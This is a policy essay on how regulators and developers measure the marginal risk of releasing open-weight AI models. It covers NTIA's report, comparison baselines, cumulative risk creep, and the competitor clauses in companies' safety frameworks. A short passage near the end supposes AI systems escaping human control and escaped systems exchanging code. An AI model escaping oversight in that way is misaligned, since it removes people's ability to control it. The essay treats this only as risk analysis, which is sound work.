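NTIA received 332 comments and quoted 17 of them as evidence of general agreement on marginal risk. Besides those named earlier, such as Meta and Mozilla, the supporters included the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge and the data and AI company Databricks. Some of these companies publish open-weight models, so they had an interest in a test that makes restrictions harder to justify. But civil-society and health-security groups also supported the approach, so commercial interest can't explain all of the agreement.

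The commenters' agreement also covered less than the three conditions. Most of the quoted commenters who named a baseline mentioned closed models and existing technologies. Only the Center for Democracy and Technology named smaller AI models, and nobody explicitly named open-weight models that had already been released. Microsoft's phrase "existing systems" could include them, but it is too broad to tell.

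Supporters of the comparison also drew different conclusions. Databricks told NTIA that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks, even for the most advanced models. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the government to consider specific policies only as it came to understand the marginal risks better. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security endorsed the comparison too, but warned that a developer's choice to leave a dangerous ability out of an open model is "far from final". The center cited Evo, a biological model that someone fine-tuned, less than a month after its release, on data about viruses that infect humans.

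### Evidence that may arrive too late

NTIA admitted that risks meeting all three conditions were hard to assess. Most research examined models that were already public, which helps establish the baseline for a new model but cannot measure the harm from an unreleased one. The agency warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting models might therefore appear only after their release.

Nobody can recall published weights, so evidence of marginal harm may arrive too late for a restriction to work. A regulator who waits for proof will tend to approve the first dangerous release and learn from it how to judge later ones.

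NTIA proposed watching closed models for early warnings. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, officials would have some time to prepare before an open-weight model matched it. The agency called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to track its length. Commenters estimated it at six months to a year and a half, though Meta said no general estimate was possible. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen it.

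This plan can clash with the closed-model condition. Suppose a closed model learns to break into power-grid computers in January, and officials expect an open-weight model to do the same by December. If "closed" means rivals already on sale, the ability enters the baseline in January, and the open-weight release in December counts as adding nothing new. The closed model's new ability, which officials took as a warning, then becomes a reason to allow the release. The clash disappears only if the closed service keeps the ability from attackers, because publishing the weights would then give them something new.

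Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) listed the amount of risk that open-weight models add compared with closed ones as an open question.

### The recommendation to monitor

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the weights of dual-use models, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, finding that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

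The agency also thought that a ban would cut off research that could supply the missing evidence, and that people could still download models from countries without a similar ban. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. The government could restrict access to model weights or take steps that did not affect the models, such as controlling dangerous materials. The report also recommended that the government encourage audits of dual-use models, including closed ones, and require them where appropriate. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

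An appendix shows how officials might make decisions about weapons. They would ask how much training someone needs to build a particular weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to an average adult's knowledge. They would also ask how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If the task takes a specialised doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the appendix's grid suggests doing nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the grid suggests that officials consider restricting certain models or the materials.

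NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration. Experts would consider how much help the model adds, but the grid depends on who can build the weapon, whether or not other models already make that possible. Its restrictions on models cover open weights and access to closed models together, so a danger shared by both could trigger action even though it would count as zero added risk under the closed-model condition. For severe harms, this grid is a better guide to action than the three conditions.

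### What became of the recommendation

US policy has largely been consistent with the advice not to restrict open weights. On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published an export rule that covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The rule excluded models whose weights were public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on export controls, explains.

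President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report. A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, required officials to review everything the government had done under the rescinded order. NTIA's recommendations had never been binding, so there was no restriction on weights to repeal.

The new administration favoured openness more strongly than NTIA had. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 strongly endorsed open models and, as FedScoop reported, described them as having "geostrategic value". The plan also put NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open-weight models for danger, in charge of meetings to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, according to Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

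Monitoring has made less progress. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), President Trump's June 2026 order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. The reviews set up under the order reportedly exempt open-weight models. Testing closed models could still provide some of the early warnings NTIA wanted, but it cannot show what people do with open weights after downloading them.

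Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, which criticizes the exemption, calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. NTIA similarly warns that the risks of both open and closed models need managing. Industry groups are more worried about losing access. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (December 2, 2026) reported that BSA was pressing lawmakers to keep the models available, citing benefits such as lower AI costs.

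## Should a release be compared with older technology, closed models or weights already public?

Under NTIA's conditions, a release had to be riskier than every comparator before its risk counted. If a regulator uses a single baseline instead, the choice of baseline can decide the result. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

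The release therefore added little risk on this test compared with closed models or weights already public, but it may have added a lot compared with search engines and textbooks alone, because a novice could now download something close to an expert's advice.

### Older technology

A comparison with tools from before modern AI captures everything that AI has added to a danger. If novices can now attempt attacks that once took an expert, this baseline will show that change, however many models contributed to it. The baseline also stays fixed, so a developer can't improve its result by waiting for a rival to release a more dangerous model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that fixed baselines offer consistency and clear benchmarks.

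A baseline without language models can also draw on historical data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts from this baseline and estimates its risks from incident reports, case studies and the past frequency of attacks. No comparable record exists for a baseline that includes last month's models.

Comparing a release with older technology can attribute to it risk that other tools already created. Suppose a novice's chance of carrying out some attack is 2% with a search engine, 10% with the best tools now available, including models whose weights are already public, and 11% with a new open-weight model. The comparison with a search engine attributes nine percentage points of risk to the new model, although blocking it would prevent only one. If twenty developers released similar models, the comparison would attribute nine points to each, for a total of 180, even if the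 novice's chance never rose above 11%. The Frontier Model Forum also objects that a fixed standard could put a careful company at a commercial disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

This baseline isn't always strict, either. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. A comparison with the web could therefore show almost no added risk from the models of that time.

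### Models below the dual-use line

A law that puts duties on powerful models should address a risk those models add. If exempt models help attackers just as much, the law imposes costs, but attackers can use the exempt models instead. Comparing a dual-use model with models outside the definition tests for this.

But the answer depends on how "tens of billions" of parameters is interpreted. Suppose a model with 13 billion parameters gives an attacker an 8% chance of success, smaller models give 3%, and a new model with 70 billion parameters gives 11%. If the phrase means 10 billion or more, the 13-billion-parameter model counts as dual-use and is excluded from the baseline, so the new model adds eight percentage points. If it means 20 billion or more, the older model stays in the baseline and the new one adds only three, even though the attacker has the same options in both cases. This baseline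 is useful for checking whether a legal definition covers the right models, but it is a poor way to judge a particular release.

### Closed models

Comparing open and closed models of similar ability isolates the effect of openness. A regulator needs that comparison to answer the question, raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), of whether open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or get special exemptions, such as from reporting rules.

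The weakness of comparing a release with closed models is that the result depends on those models' safeguards. Suppose anyone with full use of a model succeeds at an attack 11% of the time. If a closed service stops nine in ten attackers, and those it stops fail, the average success rate falls to 1.1%, and publishing the weights adds 9.9 percentage points. If the service stops only one in ten, the average is 9.9%, and publishing adds 1.1 points. The same open-weight model therefore appears much safer when the closed service has weak safeguards.

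In 2024, NTIA acknowledged that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was limited, and said that closed models' protections might prove very important. Those protections are also hard for outsiders to assess. Williams and colleagues note that companies may keep some safeguards confidential, that a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them, and that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for evaluating even their own. A regulator who uses closed models as the baseline needs access to the closed service's defences as well as to the open-weight model.

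### The same model with restricted access

Kapoor and colleagues allow a hypothetical baseline in which the developer offers the same model only through an API. This baseline comes closest to the choice a developer usually faces. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, likewise says that developers are often deciding which release channel to use, not whether to release at all.

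Z.AI gives its own staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. A staged release also gives regulators a less hypothetical baseline, because they can observe how people use the API before judging how much risk publishing the weights would add.

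If a model has not first been offered as a hosted service, someone has to guess how many attackers such a service would stop. A developer that wants to publish the weights has an incentive to assume the service's safeguards would be weak, because that makes publication look no worse than hosting. A small developer may not be able to afford a hosted service, in which case its real alternative is to release nothing.

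The comparison can also leave out benefits. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method cannot weigh the benefits of openness against its risks and does not consider what society loses when a developer withholds a model. The method also does not account for unforeseen risks, which are a reason to favour restricted access because a developer can still withdraw it.

### Weights already public

This baseline best reflects what withholding one model can prevent, which is why NTIA tied it to decisions about restricting weights.

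The baseline has to include foreign models, since attackers can download those too. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and argues that the United States would worsen the safety risks by leaving open-weight development to China. Whether or not that argument is right, an American regulator who ignored Chinese models would overestimate how much harm an American restriction could prevent.

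The objection to using already released models as the baseline is that each risky release makes the next one easier to defend. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects this practice as a "slippery slope", but allows that comparing a new language model with other available models, instead of the web, could be valuable for assessing marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it is unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own systems or only its competitors'. If it includes its own, the company could benefit from its past mistakes. The paper also warns against counting models that competitors are expected to build, because each company might then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

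Williams and colleagues compare the problem to asbestos. In their example, a worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that its precautions would not have saved the worker, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The analogy is a good argument for making developers answer for harm their models contribute to, but a weaker one for blocking a release. Regulators block releases to prevent future harm, and in this case blocking the release would not prevent any.

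A public model also counts as a substitute only if attackers will use it. Williams and colleagues point out that criminals may not know which model would help them most, or may find it hard to switch models. A famous, easy-to-use release can therefore add risk even if an obscure one with the same abilities has been online for months.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen, divides baselines by whether they include modern AI systems. Web search is pre-AI by this test, while closed models on sale and weights already public are post-AI. A restricted release of the model being assessed is also post-AI if the assessor assumes that today's other models remain available.

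"Pre-AI" is an imprecise term. The paper's example is a world with only 2023-level technology, but ChatGPT and Llama 2 both existed in 2023. A regulator should therefore give a cutoff date or list the tools the baseline includes.

A simple equation connects the two:

**pre-AI marginal risk = post-AI marginal risk + the risk that existing AI has already added**

In the earlier example, the new model adds nine points to the novice's chances under the pre-AI baseline and one under the post-AI baseline. Existing AI accounts for the other eight. A developer that reports only the post-AI figure omits those eight points. If it reports only the pre-AI figure, readers can't tell that its own release added just one point.

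Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Extracts that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025 illustrate this. The last column describes each extract in the workshop paper's terms.

| Developer | What the policy considers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Added capability over available tools and information, including open-weight models | Post-AI |
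| Amazon | Added help beyond public research or "existing tools, such as internet search" | Unclear, since "tools" could include AI models |
| Meta | Whether a threat would not materialise "without this particular model" | Apparently post-AI, since other models would remain |
| OpenAI | Whether a rival has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards | Post-AI when adjusting safeguards |

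OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Two developers could still report that a model adds no significant risk and mean quite different things. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

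### Matching the baseline to the decision

Much of the disagreement over baselines comes from using one comparison for several decisions. In the earlier example, the new model gives a novice an 11% chance of success. The table shows what a regulator would find if a well-guarded closed service with the same abilities gave the novice a 3% chance.

| Decision | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should open-weight models face stricter rules than closed ones? | A closed model of equal ability, with its actual safeguards | Openness adds 8 points |
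| Should this release go ahead? | Everything attackers could use if it did not | The release adds 1 point |
| Is society's total exposure acceptable? | A fixed pre-AI baseline, or a limit on absolute risk | The chance has risen from 2% to 11% |

These results do not conflict. Openness makes a large difference to models of this ability, which may justify stricter rules for future models that go beyond what is already public. But blocking this particular model would achieve little. If society had decided it could tolerate a 5% chance, existing tools would have exceeded that limit before the developer applied for release.

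Hosting the model instead of publishing it would not help much here, because attackers already have a 10% chance of success with public weights. If the best public weights gave them only a 4% chance, hosting would help a great deal.

A baseline that includes existing AI is unsuitable for measuring total exposure. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that the concept of marginal risk is used to justify unacceptable risk-taking. It says that because there are only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reader replied with a hypothetical counterexample in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making it safe, and the first to build one determines the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89% with three developers and 86%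 with two, so each developer adds about three percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the total.

The reply corrects the post's arithmetic but strengthens the post's complaint. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the world faced near-certain disaster. A regulator would have to consider the 89% figure and probably restrain all three developers together.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether the baseline should be fixed or moving. The choice is easier for a regulator, which can use a moving baseline to judge a release and a fixed one to judge whether the total danger calls for other action. It is still hard to decide what to do about a series of releases that each add little to a total that is already too high.

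### Should precaution keep open models behind the frontier?

Some developers follow an informal rule of publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss for release partly because it was less capable than closed models, including GPT-5, which the company released two days after gpt-oss. Meta, a longtime advocate of open models, delayed its largest one and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

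The commentary opposes requiring open models to trail closed ones. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and cheaper measures cannot reduce it. Many of those measures do not involve the model's developer. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and laboratory suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. If open models always had to trail closed ones, everyone who needed the best AI would depend on a few companies whose models they could not inspect or adapt. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

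The commentary concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw. But it found little evidence of a material increase in catastrophic risk, partly because even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Mythos has since made that last claim untenable for cyberattacks, but the commentary's argument about who should bear the burden of proof does not depend on it.

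Other writers think an irreversible release needs a stricter test. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because a closed provider's controls can reduce some of the risk. It also says developers should judge a model by the highest capability a well-resourced team could get from it through retraining.

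In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for justifying gpt-oss by comparing it with existing models. They call this baseline "a moving target" and object that the company applied its own rules without external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues want conditions that become stricter as models become more capable, and suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

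The two sides disagree about how much more benefit comes from publishing a model's weights than from hosting it. In an earlier example, an unnoticed ability caused $6 million of damage when the developer hosted the model and $72 million when it published the weights. Suppose either release would bring $3 million in benefits, and a regulator refuses any release whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. The regulator would then refuse the hosted model if the chance of such an ability were above 50%, but refuse publication if it were above about 4%. If publication instead brought $36 million in benefits, because far more people could adapt the model, the cut-off would be 50% for both.

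The irreversibility of a release therefore justifies a stricter test when wider access increases the possible harm more than the benefits. That is likely for weapons that could kill thousands of people, and much less likely for phishing emails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that when models aren't capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

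Neither side has good reason to make the closed frontier the limit, because it shows how a model ranks rather than how dangerous it is. If the best closed models were harmless, the limit would block useful releases without reducing risk. If they could cripple a hospital network unaided, the limit would still allow the release of a model just behind them, which might be able to do the same.

Concordia AI and Z.AI use the frontier more sensibly, to decide how closely to examine a release. A model that exceeds the best closed ones gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. Crossing a separate "red line" for dangers such as biological threats suspends a release, regardless of how the model ranks.

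The two sides are closer on testing than on restrictions. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept, if necessary, a requirement for outside evaluations before release and a documented decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. They still differ over what to do when the tests are inconclusive. The commentary calls for confident evidence before any restriction and dismisses many warnings as speculative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harms. When a danger could kill many people, proof from observed harm would come too late, so regulators should accept this broader range of evidence and require the developer to show that publication is safe.

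## Can every release pass while total risk keeps growing?

Total risk can keep growing while every release passes if the regulator compares each release with a world that already contains the earlier ones. Suppose the rule lets each new open-weight model add up to 5% to the risk left by the last, and twelve developers in turn add the full 5%. If expected harm starts at 100 units, the first release raises it to 105, the second to 110.25 and the twelfth to about 180, a total increase of about 80%.

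The Frontier Model Forum calls this growth in total risk "risk creep". Because the allowance is a percentage, it grows with the risk, so the first developer may add 5 units and the twelfth about 8.6. A flat allowance of 5 units would slow the growth to 60% over twelve releases, but the thirteenth developer could still add another 5.

Developers can also stay within the limit by spreading an increase in risk over several releases. A model that raises risk by 20% would fail a 5% test, but four successive versions that each raise it by 4.7% would all pass and together raise it by about 20%. A limit on each release also doesn't control how fast total risk grows. If ten companies each add 1% a month, risk more than triples in a year.

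Total risk doesn't have to grow. If each release adds 5% to the risk, but banks, software companies and laboratories then improve their defences enough to cut it by 5%, the total after twelve releases is about 3% lower than at the start. But a regulator who tests only one release at a time can't tell whether the total is rising or falling.

### Why creep is harder to reverse with open weights

If a regulator discovers that twelve closed models have together raised risk by 80%, it can order their developers to restore safeguards or shut the models down, but if the weights are public, it can only improve defences. This is the main reason *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging an open-weight release by earlier ones. According to the paper, using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially as more models appear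 each year. It adds that many models without sufficient safeguards are already in circulation, so the comparison starts from a poor standard.

Risk creeps up only if each release adds something, so the warning does not apply to a model that gives attackers nothing beyond their best existing tool.

But each addition may be too small to detect. Suppose a regulator's trials can't reliably detect an increase of less than three percentage points in an attacker's chance of success. Ten releases that each add two points could all appear to add nothing, even though together they raise the attacker's chance by twenty points. The same could happen under the EU's code of practice if each approved model can serve as the reference for the next.

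### What six companies have allowed themselves

AI companies already make this kind of comparison. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues examined thirteen organisations' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing severe risks from their models. At least six of the organisations considered risk relative to competitors' models, either explicitly or implicitly.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used the comparison to help decide whether a model was dangerous enough to need special treatment. Meta's test was whether a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would be critical, because an attacker without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test.

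Google DeepMind used the comparison to decide how securely to protect a model's weights from theft. Its first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors. Under the February 2025 version, the company's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that provision in September 2025 but still allowed itself to adjust security if publicly available models had similar abilities and weaker security.

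That exception had also been narrower. The version the Frontier Model Forum quoted in June 2025 counted only similar models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version dropped this condition, so even a model that had already contributed to severe harm could justify weaker security for the next one.

These four companies' clauses are as of October 2025. Anthropic has changed its policy considerably since then, and OpenAI is revising its own.

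#### OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause on competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model it rated above "medium risk". In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The clause also requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the rival's model has high or critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, and to share information showing that OpenAI's own safeguards remain stronger.

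The condition that a company stay more protective than its rival prevents companies from repeatedly undercutting one another, but it ties the minimum standard to the least careful company. Suppose most companies' safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and a reckless newcomer's stop 10%. If this were the only condition, the others could all drop to 11%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is therefore more important, and it depends on what OpenAI considers a "meaningful" increase.

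OpenAI continued to use the framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance that called the existing framework the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. The clause covers critical models, so it could now affect the safeguards on a product that OpenAI sells.

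#### Anthropic

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. The condition became much broader in October 2024. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because the added risk "would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also promised to keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer.

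Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Before the rewrite, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

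Some protections still do not depend on competitors. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its safeguards against its models helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It does not guarantee a level of safety for more advanced dangers, such as AI that can do the work of its entire research staff.

The new policy adds duties for cases where Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If the company judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the risk report by themselves, but if the comparison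 plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

Competitors' behaviour can also make the policy stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match or exceed those measures. It makes no equivalent promise to remain safer than a reckless competitor.

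GovAI, which published the October brief, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new disclosures make a gradual rise in total risk easier to see, but the policy sets no level at which the rise would have to stop.

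### The case for responding to competitors

Safeguards cost money, slow down releases and sometimes block legitimate users. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year to stop people using its model to plan cyberattacks, and then a rival publishes an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. If every attacker the company turns away downloads the rival's model instead, the $50 million no longer prevents any cyberattacks. The company might protect more people by spending the money on software defences.

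Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind similarly argued that some measures protect society only if every relevant company adopts them.

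Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive, but their main objection is that its assumptions often fail. They also mention reasons for a company to keep higher standards even under competition. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company that recognises a danger and later weakens its protections may struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable.

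The argument is stronger for safeguards than for the decision to publish weights, because a company that relaxes a filter in response to a rival can restore it if the rival improves, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

### Three things a company would have to show

Before lowering its safeguards, a company would have to show that the rival's model has the dangerous ability. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while working out whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may relax its safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

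It would also have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. This is hard because of the secrecy described earlier, and because companies can achieve similar protection by different methods. One may remove dangerous material from its training data while another filters the model's answers, so the absence of a familiar safeguard is weak evidence that a model is less protected.

Both tasks are easier when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can download it, test it and try to remove its safeguards. A company can therefore have fairly good evidence about the model's abilities and safeguards, which it would rarely have about a closed model.

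The company's hardest task is to show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. It has to decide how large an increase is "meaningful", which safeguards to relax and by how much, and then predict how attackers and ordinary users will respond. The frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed did not explain how companies would do any of this.

If a company had an 80% chance of being right on each of the three points, and its errors were independent, it would be right on all three only about half the time. Commercial pressure also makes errors that favor release more likely, because it gives the company a reason to overrate its own protections and underrate its rival's.

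### When total risk rises anyway

Even a company with perfect information about its rival could increase total risk by matching its rival's lack of safeguards. Suppose 100 attackers try to misuse the company's model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. The rival's public model has the same abilities and no safeguards, but only 60 of the 90 know about it and can get it running, and the other 30 give up. If the company removes its safeguards because "attackers can already get this elsewhere", those 30 can misuse its model.

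Williams and colleagues think that switching models is probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one is relatively difficult. Someone who uses a closed model through a web browser may need expensive hardware and some technical skill to run an open one. The existence of a dangerous open-weight model is therefore a weaker reason to relax the safeguards on a popular closed service than it may seem.

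Accidental harm depends on the number of people exposed. Suppose a poorly guarded chatbot causes a serious mental health crisis in one of every 100,000 users. If it has 10 million users, it causes 100 such crises. If a rival company with 30 million different users adopts the same weak safeguards, its chatbot causes another 300.

Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Suppose an attack has two independent stages. Model A gives an attacker a 60% chance of completing the first stage and a 20% chance of completing the second, while model B gives 20% and 60%. Either model alone gives a 12% chance of completing the attack. An attacker who uses A for the first stage and B for the second has a 36% chance. If A is already public, a test that compares the two models separately will show no added risk from B, but releasing B triples the attacker's chance of success.

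*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends evaluating how models interact, because testing them one by one may understate the risk. Assessors can't test every combination, but they can start by testing a new model with the public models most likely to supply the capabilities it lacks.

Some dangers could come from an AI system itself rather than from a user. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, nearly double the risk from one model. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. But developers use similar methods, so their models may share flaws. If the second model would fail only in circumstances where the first had already failed, it would add much less risk.

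In the earlier example of an 89% chance of catastrophe, each of the three developers added about a thirtieth of the total. With three independent risks of 1%, the total is just under 3% and each developer adds about a third of it. So when the total risk is low, a competitor's recklessness hardly reduces a company's contribution.

### What the transport rule does differently

The European transport principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") shows that regulators can compare new technology with existing technology without weakening standards, because the requirement becomes stricter as existing systems become safer. A clause that lets a company weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor's weak ones loosens the requirement instead.

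Transport also differs from AI because a new system often replaces an old one. If an operator replaces a signalling system with one at least as safe, and traffic stays the same, total risk doesn't rise. A new open-weight model doesn't remove earlier models from people's computers, so even a strict GAMAB rule for AI would allow total risk to grow as more models reached more people.

A regulator could still apply this principle by comparing each release with the safest practical way of providing similar benefits, rather than with the most dangerous model available. If one developer found that it could remove detailed pathogen data from training at little cost, later developers of open-weight models would have to do the same or achieve equal protection. Anthropic's policy includes a voluntary version of this, a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when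 the cost is similar.

A rule that used hosted models as the safest alternative would block most releases of open-weight models with dangerous abilities, because hosted models are nearly always easier to control. Comparing each release with the safest open-weight model of similar usefulness would raise standards without deciding in advance whether anyone may publish such models.

Williams and colleagues note that in biosecurity, when several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low. But unlike AI developers, those laboratories are strictly regulated. And if each laboratory has the same independent chance of an accidental leak, the second adds almost as much risk as the first.

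### A fixed reference date

The simplest remedy for creep is to keep the baseline fixed. Suppose the regulator in the opening example compared every release with the original 100 units and allowed a rise of no more than 20%. The first three releases would pass, leaving risk at about 116. The fourth would fail because it would raise risk to almost 122.

Anthropic uses a fixed date in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers AI that would let a well-resourced team do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The comparison is with, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so better models released since then don't make the threshold harder to reach.

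The Frontier Model Forum objects that developers may be unable to sustain a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A regulator can deal with the second objection by fixing only the AI part of the baseline. The baseline would then be what an attacker could do with today's laboratory equipment, against today's defences, using only the AI models available in 2023.

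Updating the baseline date is riskier because if a regulator resets it every year and allows a 20% increase each time, risk can rise by almost 150% in five years. A reset is reasonable to correct a factual error in the baseline, but not just because the number of approved releases has made the old limit inconvenient.

A fixed baseline date also misses growth in total risk when several models cause separate harms at the same time. Suppose twelve companies release companion chatbots to different groups of users, and each chatbot adds harm equal to 5% of the 2023 level. Tested separately, every chatbot is within a 20% limit, but together they add 60%. A fixed date works best when each new model replaces the last as the attacker's preferred tool, because comparing the new model with 2023 then shows the whole increase.

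### A cap on cumulative risk

A cap covers both situations because it applies to total risk. The regulator keeps a running total for each kind of harm and intervenes when it reaches, say, 120 units. Better defences lower the total, so a developer might be allowed to add 5 units if it pays for measures that remove 5.

Deciding who gets to use the allowance would be difficult. In the opening example, the first three developers would use almost 16 of the 20 units and leave about 4 for everyone else. A first-come, first-served rule would reward developers for releasing early, which is a bad incentive because careful testing takes time. A regulator could hold some of the allowance back for models with unusually large benefits, but it would then have to judge those benefits.

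Foreign releases are a bigger problem. If a developer abroad publishes weights that add 10 units, the total may exceed the cap before any domestic developer has applied. Refusing domestic models that add no further risk would not lower the total. A national cap can show when the country needs stronger defences or an international agreement, but it can't guarantee that total risk stays below the limit.

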